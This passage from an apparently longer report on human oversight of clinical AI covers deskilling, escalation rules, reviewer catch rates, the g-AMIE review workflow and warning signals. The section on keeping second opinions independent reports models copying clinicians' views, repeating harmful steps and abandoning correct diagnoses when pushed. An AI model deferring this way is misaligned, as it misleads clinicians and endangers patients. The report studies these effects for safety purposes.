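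A Norwegian trial that included less experienced doctors found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the same three periods.

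The inexperienced doctors' final figure reflects a change in who did the colonoscopies, not a lasting improvement. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original detection rate, this change alone would have raised the average to 35.8%. So the software helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing lasting from it. Some of them did so few colonoscopies that the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

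The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work during a period when they were using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian trial measured it after AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be little help to a hospital whose system fails one night, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be working unaided during a period when they otherwise used AI.

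Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for the software, since they benefit most. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), which draws on aviation, suggests instead that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access until they have basic clinical competence. The two recommendations are compatible if trainees gain access only after showing competence, since even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A hospital could assess each skill separately. A junior who has shown they can adjust basal insulin unaided could then use AI for that task but not yet for mealtime doses.

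Juniors with access to AI still need to practise without it. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, suggest reserving a proportion of cases, such as one in five, for this. Patients in those cases lose the benefit of the AI's advice. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when the software was on. Hunton and colleagues also suggest that trainees assess the case before seeing the AI's output. This avoids most of the loss because the patient still benefits from the advice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI don't hide a decline in unaided skill.

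### When to call a senior

A mandatory discussion needs a clear trigger. A hospital could require juniors to call before they act if any of the following applies:

- The advice would change their recorded plan by more than a limit set by the department.
- A wrong decision could cause serious harm before anyone next reviews the patient.
- The system recommends less care than the junior had planned, such as discharging the patient or cancelling a test.
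- The advice depends on a fact that the junior can't confirm.
- A colleague is urging the junior to follow advice that they had meant to reject.

The department's limit keeps the number of calls manageable. Physicians in the intensive care simulation changed a dose in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice. At that rate, without a limit, a junior who made ten decisions would have to call four or five times. The triggers don't depend on the junior feeling unsure, because in the eardrum experiment wrong advice did not lower participants' confidence.

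The junior's report can be short. For the insulin patient, it might be:

| What the junior reports | Example |
|---|---|
| The question they asked the system | What dose of basal insulin should this patient have tonight? |
| The facts they entered | The current dose of 20 units and the last three fasting glucose readings |
| Their own view | Stay at 20 units, because the patient has eaten little today |
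| The AI's advice | Increase to 24 units |

The junior should give their own view before reporting the AI's advice, so that the senior can think about the patient before hearing it. The junior should also report the facts as they entered them into the system. A tidied-up summary could include a kidney result that the system never received, and the senior would then assume the AI had taken it into account.

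Hunton and colleagues list questions for supervisors, several of which suit a phone call at night. What might the junior have left out of the prompt, and why? What in the output would they verify before acting on it, and how? If the recommendation were wrong, how would they know, and what would they do next? In the example, the first question should bring out the missing kidney result. The senior should also ask the junior to recheck the chart during the call, because the physicians in the simulation didn't recheck it unprompted.

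Questions that mainly serve teaching can wait until morning. Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching). The supervisor asks how the junior reached the diagnosis and used the AI, then what evidence supports or contradicts the conclusion. The junior then reflects on gaps in their knowledge and their use of AI, and the supervisor gives feedback and teaches to those gaps. AAAAI's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the US allergy specialists' society, condenses the method into a few prompts, such as asking the learner to "think out loud". None of these sources reports a trial showing that the method prevents errors or protects skills, so a hospital that adopts it should check whether its juniors improve.

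Supervisors may know less about the software than the juniors they supervise. Hunton and colleagues add that supervisors may be comfortable checking advice on a straightforward problem but less confident in a complex or unfamiliar case. The senior on call may then need to phone a specialist, and the hospital should specify which one in its rule.

For routine cases that don't trigger a call, *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically examine learners' AI interaction logs. Supervisors can see from a log whether a junior always asks the AI before thinking about the case, or enters two facts when six are needed. They need protected time for this, and they can only read logs from tools the hospital provides.

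### Tools the supervisor can't see

Many clinicians also use consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT on their own phones, outside the hospital's oversight, a practice known as shadow AI. If a junior passes on a chatbot's suggestion as "I'd like to go up to 24 units", the senior may take it as the junior's own judgement and check it less carefully than they would a computer's. The junior may also present the case fluently with the chatbot's help and so seem to understand it better than they do.

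Hunton and colleagues worry that private use replaces conversations with colleagues. A colleague might look doubtful or ask a follow-up question, while a chatbot rarely challenges the user's reasoning. A confident answer may also remove the unease that would have made the junior call someone.

It is unclear how common this is among juniors. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, a 2026 survey of resident physicians in Japan, found that they made limited use of generative AI as a search engine and knew too little about it, particularly those who didn't use it. A hospital therefore can't assume that juniors who haven't used AI will use it well once they start.

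British regulators mostly leave individual doctors to decide when to use a chatbot. According to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a product would most likely have to be registered as a medical device if its developer claims it is suitable for medical use, but most chatbots' developers make no such claim. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them to use their professional judgement. A junior therefore needs the hospital to say whether they may ask a chatbot about a dose.

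A ban is simple but hard to enforce on personal phones. Fulcher argues that hospitals won't solve the problem by "telling clinicians what not to do at 1am" and should offer an approved tool that is just as easy to reach. Fulcher's employer, Wolters Kluwer, sells clinical decision support and would benefit from this. The argument is still good, because an approved tool leaves a record that supervisors can check, and a junior who is too reluctant to wake a consultant will probably look for help elsewhere.

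Juniors also need to be able to admit that they used another AI tool. Sánchez cites a report that the General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI, so juniors have reason to fear the consequences. A senior can make disclosure easier by asking on every call whether the junior has consulted any AI, including on a phone, in the same tone they would use to ask which guideline the junior followed. The hospital can still forbid juniors to enter patients' details into a personal account. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a 2026 study of nurses, suggests testing whether supervisors' involvement encourages staff to report unsafe AI use, but its data show only associations.

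Some juniors will say no when the answer is yes. Abdulnour and colleagues suggest having learners present some cases without AI, to test whether they can solve problems on their own. A supervisor can test this on any ward round by changing one fact, such as the patient's kidney function, and asking what the junior would do now. If the junior can't say, they need closer supervision for that decision, whichever tool they have been using.

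## How senior clinicians review the output

When a junior clinician phones about an insulin dose, the senior can question the person who used the system. A senior who reviews the output directly may have to judge the recommendation solely from what is on the screen.

### What a reviewer needs

Approval works as a check only if the reviewer can find an error and stop it. To review a proposed increase from 20 to 24 units of insulin for a patient with failing kidneys, the reviewer needs the source facts, including the latest kidney result, because the AI's summary may leave it out. They need time to look for that result and enough expertise in diabetes to know why it matters. They also need the authority to refuse the increase on their own judgement, and a way to reach the patient before the evening injection.

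Competence depends on the case as well as on rank. A consultant cardiologist outranks a diabetes nurse but may know less about adjusting insulin. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) advises clinicians to use AI only within their existing expertise and to ask a human colleague about cases outside it. Lawton and colleagues also want hospitals to state in writing that nobody expects clinicians to defer to the AI. They think AI advice will rarely be obviously wrong, so a reviewer will more often have to refuse advice that is defensible but not best for the patient.

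A hospital can grant a reviewer all of this on paper and still send more cases than anyone could check.

### How g-AMIE holds back advice

Google's g-AMIE is the most fully described system built around a reviewer's approval. The name stands for "guardrailed" AMIE, a version of the company's medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how a case moves through it:

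1. The AI interviews the patient by text about symptoms, medical history and medication until it has a list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to narrow the list.
3. It summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.
4. It writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
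5. A primary care physician reads the case, edits the note and message if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the interview, a separate AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the agent tries up to three times to rewrite it. Such advice means diagnosing the patient or recommending a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change for them. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

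The boundary of individual advice is not always clear. Three medical students labelled whether each of 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations contained individual advice, and their agreement was only 80%.

The reviewer's screen shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Google's researchers designed the screen after interviewing 10 outpatient physicians. All of them wanted the note in a format that doctors already use, with separate parts for what the patient reports, measurements, the assessment and the plan. They also wanted to see the conversation and edit the note. The screen therefore shows the reviewer the facts from the interview, but not facts that the AI never asked about.

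### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a primary care physician in the first years of independent practice. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and they wrote the same kind of note and message.

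Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the cases. They did not know whether an AI or a person had done each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for each patient. Finally, 19 other physicians evaluated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
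| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE did best on diagnosis and overall quality. But the researchers had designed the workflow for an AI, and the clinicians had no training in interviewing patients by text while withholding their opinion. All the authors worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that g-AMIE would outperform clinicians in a clinic.

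The last row is more relevant to a hospital that relies on review. The reviewers edited often and thought half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant change. They added tests, moved patients to a higher level of care and shortened long passages. But the evaluators found that these edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13.

This may be partly a statistical effect. The diagnoses from g-AMIE were better to begin with, so changes were more likely to worsen than improve them. The reviewers and evaluators may also have had different ideas of what a note is for, since some reviewers edited with billing in mind. Even so, the experienced physicians did not reliably improve the AI's diagnoses.

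Many problems also remained after review. The evaluators considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7%, that there was too little information. They rated the overall quality as poor or worse in only 20% of cases, so a message that was not edited properly was not necessarily dangerous.

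Reviewers were better at correcting invented or misremembered facts, which they could compare with the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Clinicians' notes contained such errors at least as often. Omissions are harder to spot. g-AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, more than those of either group of clinicians. Clinicians aren't expected to ask about every warning sign, but a reviewer has to notice if an important one is missing.

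Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Reviewers found the editing mentally demanding, and g-AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians'. In interviews afterwards, reviewers asked for more ways to act on a case, such as phoning the patient, scheduling tests or calling an ambulance. They might have made different decisions if they could have contacted the patient directly.

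The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what share of dangerous messages a reviewer would stop.

### Later studies with patients

In 2025, another version of AMIE interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 of these conversations. The study has since appeared in The Lancet, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

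In the Boston study, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses without g-AMIE's approval step, though only as something to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing. The physician could stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the patient became very distressed, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

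The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. With a sample of that size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints. The supervisors sometimes stepped in without stopping the chat. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once they corrected the date of an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

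Live supervision lets the reviewer reach the patient directly, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. The patient's own doctor was meant to read the transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 surveys the doctor reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary. Research staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. When a resident saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript to the resident and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan, so the senior doctor could check AMIE's conversation only if the resident passed it on.

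A larger study may provide better evidence. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health that will compare conversational AI with standard practice. They did not say whether clinicians would approve the AI's advice before patients received it. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

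### When the AI has already agreed a plan with the patient

g-AMIE's reviewers could change the plan without contradicting anything the patient had heard. The British project Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) also tested what happens without that protection. Lawton and colleagues compared six ways of dividing a decision between a clinician and an AI:

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
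|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no AI | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 2 | Recommends a treatment | Accepts or replaces the recommendation after talking to the patient |
| 3 | Highlights useful information, such as risk figures, but recommends nothing | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 4 | Highlights information and recommends a treatment | Talks to the patient and decides |
| 5 | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs off on the decision, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
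| 6 | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation and a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |

The 21 clinicians who took part ranged from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each handled three mock consultations, with actors as patients. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether to start insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the output of the mock AI. In each specialty, its advice followed clinical guidance in one scenario and contradicted it in another. In the third, the right choice was unclear, but the AI offered only one option.

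Under Model 5, every clinician chose to call the patient in, so the design saved no consultations. It was supposed to save one whenever the clinician agreed with the AI. The white paper doesn't give the number of Model 5 cases. It was probably about ten, since the clinicians handled 63 scenarios in total and the actors, who took no part in Model 5, completed surveys on 53.

One obstetric clinician found these cases difficult because the patient seemed to have already made the decision with the AI, while the clinician still needed more information. A diabetes clinician described a similar problem under Model 6, where the AI had recommended insulin to a pregnant woman against clinical guidance. The clinician expected to have to "backpedal" with a patient who thought the matter was settled. But in a Model 5 case where the AI's advice was sound, the same clinician said its conversation gave them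 more confidence in their own recommendation.

By contrast, g-AMIE's reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in only 4 of 60 cases. Several differences could explain this. The Shared CAIRE clinicians were deciding about insulin and surgery, and the AI's advice was wrong or too simple in two of every three scenarios. They also believed they would be held responsible for any harm. A hospital that adopts something like Model 5 should therefore budget for a consultation with every patient at first, and treat any that prove unnecessary as savings.

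The clinicians generally preferred Model 3, in which the AI gave them information but no recommendation. They liked having the risk figures but complained about searching through long AI conversations for the relevant facts. Their preference doesn't show that Model 3 leads to safer decisions. Other clinicians who read transcripts of the consultations agreed with the outcome 73% of the time, but Lawton and colleagues don't break that figure down by model.

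### How many unsafe recommendations get through

None of these studies reports a catch rate (the share of unsafe recommendations that reviewers stop) or a false stop rate (the share of safe ones they stop). In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The following calculation uses those rates only as an illustration, because they come from extreme doses in a simulated ward. A reviewer with a long list of ordinary cases might do much worse.

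Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are unsafe. Then:

unsafe recommendations that pass = 50 × (1 − 0.83) = 8.5

sound recommendations stopped = 950 × 0.29 = 275.5

So about 8 unsafe recommendations reach patients, and the reviewer stops about 276 sound ones. Review reduces the share of unsafe advice from 5% of all recommendations to about 1.2% of those approved, but only 13% of the 317 recommendations the reviewer stops are unsafe.

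The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Unsafe ones that pass | Sound ones stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 276 | 13% |
| Catch rate falls to 60% | 20 | 276 | 10% |
| Catch rate rises to 95% | 2.5 | 276 | 15% |
| 1% of recommendations are unsafe | 1.7 | 287 | 3% |
| 10% of recommendations are unsafe | 17 | 261 | 24% |
| False stop rate falls to 10% | 8.5 | 95 | 30% |

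Reviewing becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. If only 1% of recommendations are unsafe, the reviewer stops about 35 sound ones for every unsafe one. That encourages complacency, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of unsafe recommendations as these become rarer.

The catch rate could also be much lower from the start. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of the cases the AI got wrong. If a reviewer caught unsafe recommendations at that rate, about 27 of the 50 would pass.

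Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at three minutes each takes 50 hours. If each of the 317 stopped cases then needs 10 minutes for a call or a new plan, follow-up adds another 53 hours. About 46 of those hours go to recommendations that were sound.

| Minutes per review | Hours of review | Hours including follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 70 |
| 3 | 50 | 103 |
| 6 | 100 | 153 |

Cutting each review from three minutes to one would save 33 hours. If the catch rate fell from 83% to 60% as a result, reviewers would miss 11 or 12 more unsafe recommendations, about one for every three hours saved. The 60% figure is an assumption, and a hospital would have to measure its own reviewers at both speeds to know how many more they would miss.

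### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 17% of unsafe recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss the same recommendation only 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). One or two of the 50 unsafe recommendations would then pass, instead of the eight or nine that would pass with a single reviewer.

However, two reviewers who look at the same AI output are likely to miss some of the same errors. Suppose that 5 of the 50 can't be detected from the screen, for example because it doesn't show the kidney result that makes the dose dangerous. To catch 83% overall, each reviewer must then catch about 92% of the other 45. A second reviewer with the same screen would catch nearly all of the detectable errors that the first missed but none of those five, so just over five unsafe recommendations would still pass. The second reviewer would prevent about three errors, while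 a fully independent one would prevent about seven.

The second reviewer should work out a dose from the patient's record without seeing the AI's recommendation or the other reviewer's verdict, so that their judgment is more independent. A gap in the record could still mislead both reviewers.

A second reviewer also stops more sound advice. If either of two independent reviewers can stop a recommendation, they will stop about half of the sound ones, or 471 of 950. The two could discuss their disagreements first, but that takes more time. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research in which multiple readers improved accuracy but had a considerably higher mental workload. For most hospitals, it makes sense to reserve independent second review for decisions where an error could cause severe harm, and to fix the first reviewer's screen before hiring a second reviewer.

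### Signs that review is failing

Near-total approval is the easiest sign to see, but it is hard to interpret because a careful reviewer may also approve almost everything. If 5% of recommendations are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all recommendations and a reviewer who checks nothing approves 100%. In a week with 60 cases, that is 57 approvals versus 60. Reading the refusals and edits is more useful. A reviewer who has shortened a hundred messages but never changed a dose or added a test may be checking only the style.

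A very short review is more likely to be inadequate when the case is long. At 240 words a minute, a conversation and note of 1,200 words take five minutes to read, so someone who approves them after 20 seconds hasn't read them. Because 20 seconds may be enough for a basal insulin dose with three stable readings, a hospital should compare review times across cases of different difficulty. If a reviewer spends the same few seconds on a stable patient and on one with failing kidneys, they are probably not looking at the kidney result. The hospital can also check the system's log to see whether the reviewer opened the source documents.

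Queues grow when more cases arrive than the reviewer has time to check. A senior who has two hours a day for review and spends three minutes on each case can handle 40. If 50 arrive each day, 100 cases will be waiting after ten working days, and a new case will wait two and a half days for an answer, which is too late for a decision about tonight's insulin dose. The senior may respond by reading faster, so a queue that suddenly disappears without extra staff is also a warning sign.

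A hospital can test the catch rate directly by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's list, while making sure that an approved one can't reach a patient or a real record. Reviewers should know that such tests take place but not which cases are tests. Some mistakes should be subtle, such as a modest insulin increase for a patient whose kidney function has worsened, because nearly everyone will stop a tenfold overdose. Some invented cases should contain no mistakes, so that the hospital can also measure how often reviewers stop sound recommendations.

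A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 17 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Combining results from several reviewers gives a more reliable figure for the service, though it can hide one person who is struggling. When reviewers miss the same planted error, the hospital should first check what was on their screen and how many cases they had that day, because more training won't help if the screen left out a result they needed, such as a kidney test.

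## Order of steps and warnings that reduce wrong acceptance

Whether a clinician notices that a recommendation is wrong depends partly on when they see it and what appears beside it. A hospital can decide whether clinicians give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's, what warning accompanies the AI's answer, and whether it appears automatically or only on request. These choices affect consultants as well as juniors, since wrong advice misled both.

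### Who answers first

The main randomised trial comparing the two orders found no overall advantage in having clinicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first seems safer in theory because a clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, which means starting from that answer and adjusting too little.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 US physicians, 39 residents and 31 attendings (fully trained doctors). They had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google. They then pasted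 in the case and their answers, read the AI's response, and kept or revised their answers. Two physicians scored each case without knowing which group it came from.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a clinician would act on.

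These scores favour AI-first for accuracy, but they are weak evidence of how physicians handle wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so a physician who copied it would have done well.

The clinician-first group's initial answers show what physicians would have done without the AI. After they read its response, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of cases). The AI-first group may have had similar losses, but nobody could detect them without earlier answers for comparison. This is another reason to record the clinician's answer first, at least in a sample of cases.

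Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) directly studied wrong suggestions in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. In a randomly chosen subset, the physicians could see the AI's suggestions throughout the consultation. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it.

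When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations. Physicians who couldn't see it independently put that diagnosis first in 38.8%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Keeping the second opinion independent

In Everett and colleagues' clinician-first group, the AI received the physician's answers before giving its own. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases.

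A second opinion is useful because it may be right where the first is wrong. Suppose a clinician and an AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| How the AI answers | Cases in which the two agree | Share of agreed answers that are right | Clinician's 20 errors that the AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
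| From the facts alone | 68 | 94% | 16 |
| Copies the clinician in half of cases | 84 | 86% | 8 |
| Always copies the clinician | 100 | 80% | 0 |

The more an AI copies the clinician's judgment, the more often the two agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the judgment is correct. An AI that always copies the clinician adds no information, but its agreement may still make the clinician more confident.

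*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model answered from the case alone, then with an expert's assessment, and then with a misleading assessment that omitted the right diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps.

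On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given the expert's assessment and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading one. Some of the gain was probably copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer. The drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The models also repeated harmful next steps. Clinicians had graded each step by the harm it could do, and the researchers ran every case 20 times. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Newer models have since replaced both, so a hospital would have to test the model it plans to use.

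An AI's agreement can also be weak evidence if the clinician argued it into agreeing. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up the correct diagnosis 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so 6% to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it changed its answer in only about 27% of cases.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies for cases in which the AI has to be given the clinician's view. The first was to add a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". With it, the three models tested included the right diagnosis about as often as they did alone, or more often, even after a misleading assessment, and they still benefited from expert input. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. The second remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only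 the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that were repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept about 73% of the helpful ones. Both tests were text simulations, so they don't show what clinicians would have done with the output.

It is simpler to keep the clinician's view from the AI until both have answered. A junior doctor who has written "stay at 20 units" can ask the AI what dose the patient should have tonight without mentioning that plan. If the AI reads the patient's record, the plan has to go in a field the AI can't read. Alternatively, the software can produce its answer as soon as the facts are available and hide it until the doctor has saved a plan. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, because their clinician-first group was told to share its answers with the AI.

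Writing a plan first doesn't guarantee that the clinician will revise it for a good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital could ask clinicians who change a plan to name the fact that changed their mind, and not accept the AI's output alone as an answer.

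### Accuracy figures and colour signals

Qazi's group tested a warning shown with the AI's answer in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In 2025, the group had found that AI-trained physicians scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Physicians in one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

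The abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't separate the warning's effect on cases with wrong advice from its effect on cases with right advice. A hospital would need to know both. If the warning helped only with the three flawed recommendations, it raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. If it also made physicians doubt sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones must have been larger. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the colour, since the same physicians saw both.

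The trial's registration explains how the researchers planned to choose the colour. Three models would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Averaging several models reduces the influence of one that is overconfident. But one of the three was GPT-5.1, the model family that generated the recommendations, and all three can be wrong together. If nobody has entered the insulin patient's kidney result, all three may assign full confidence to 24 units. The green signal would then mean only that the models agree, but a busy doctor could easily think it means the dose is safe.

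A wrong green signal can do more harm than no signal. Suppose that 50 recommendations are wrong and that a clinician without any signal stops 60% of them, so 20 get through. With a simple red and green signal, the clinician stops 90% of the wrong ones marked red but only 30% of those marked green, because green is reassuring. These rates are invented for illustration:

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Marked red but accepted | Marked green and accepted | Total that get through |
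|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 25 of 50 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 20 of 50 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

At these rates, the signal helps only if it marks more than half of the wrong recommendations red. Wrong red signals lead clinicians to reject sound advice, and after enough of them, clinicians may stop taking red seriously.

Before switching on a colour signal, a hospital should run it on past cases and count how many wrong recommendations it marks green. The label should state what the colour measures, such as "three models agree". A list of missing facts would probably help more, because a doctor who reads "no kidney result in the past three months" knows what to look up. The list should appear next to the dose, since physicians in the intensive care simulation didn't look more at the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe.

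### Whether the system should wait to be asked

These measures work only if the clinician opens the system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of an AI system called SHAKED in a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later, when tiredness makes mistakes more likely.

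Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a similar problem. Its clinical officers see patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship. The first AI version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

In January 2025 Penda changed the tool so that it runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications, GPT-4o checks the entry. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

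*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
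|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

(The error rates are approximate. They follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.)

This is better evidence than a trial with written cases, because the clinicians were treating real patients. But the physicians rated notes, and an alert that prompts a clinician to write more can improve the note without improving the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

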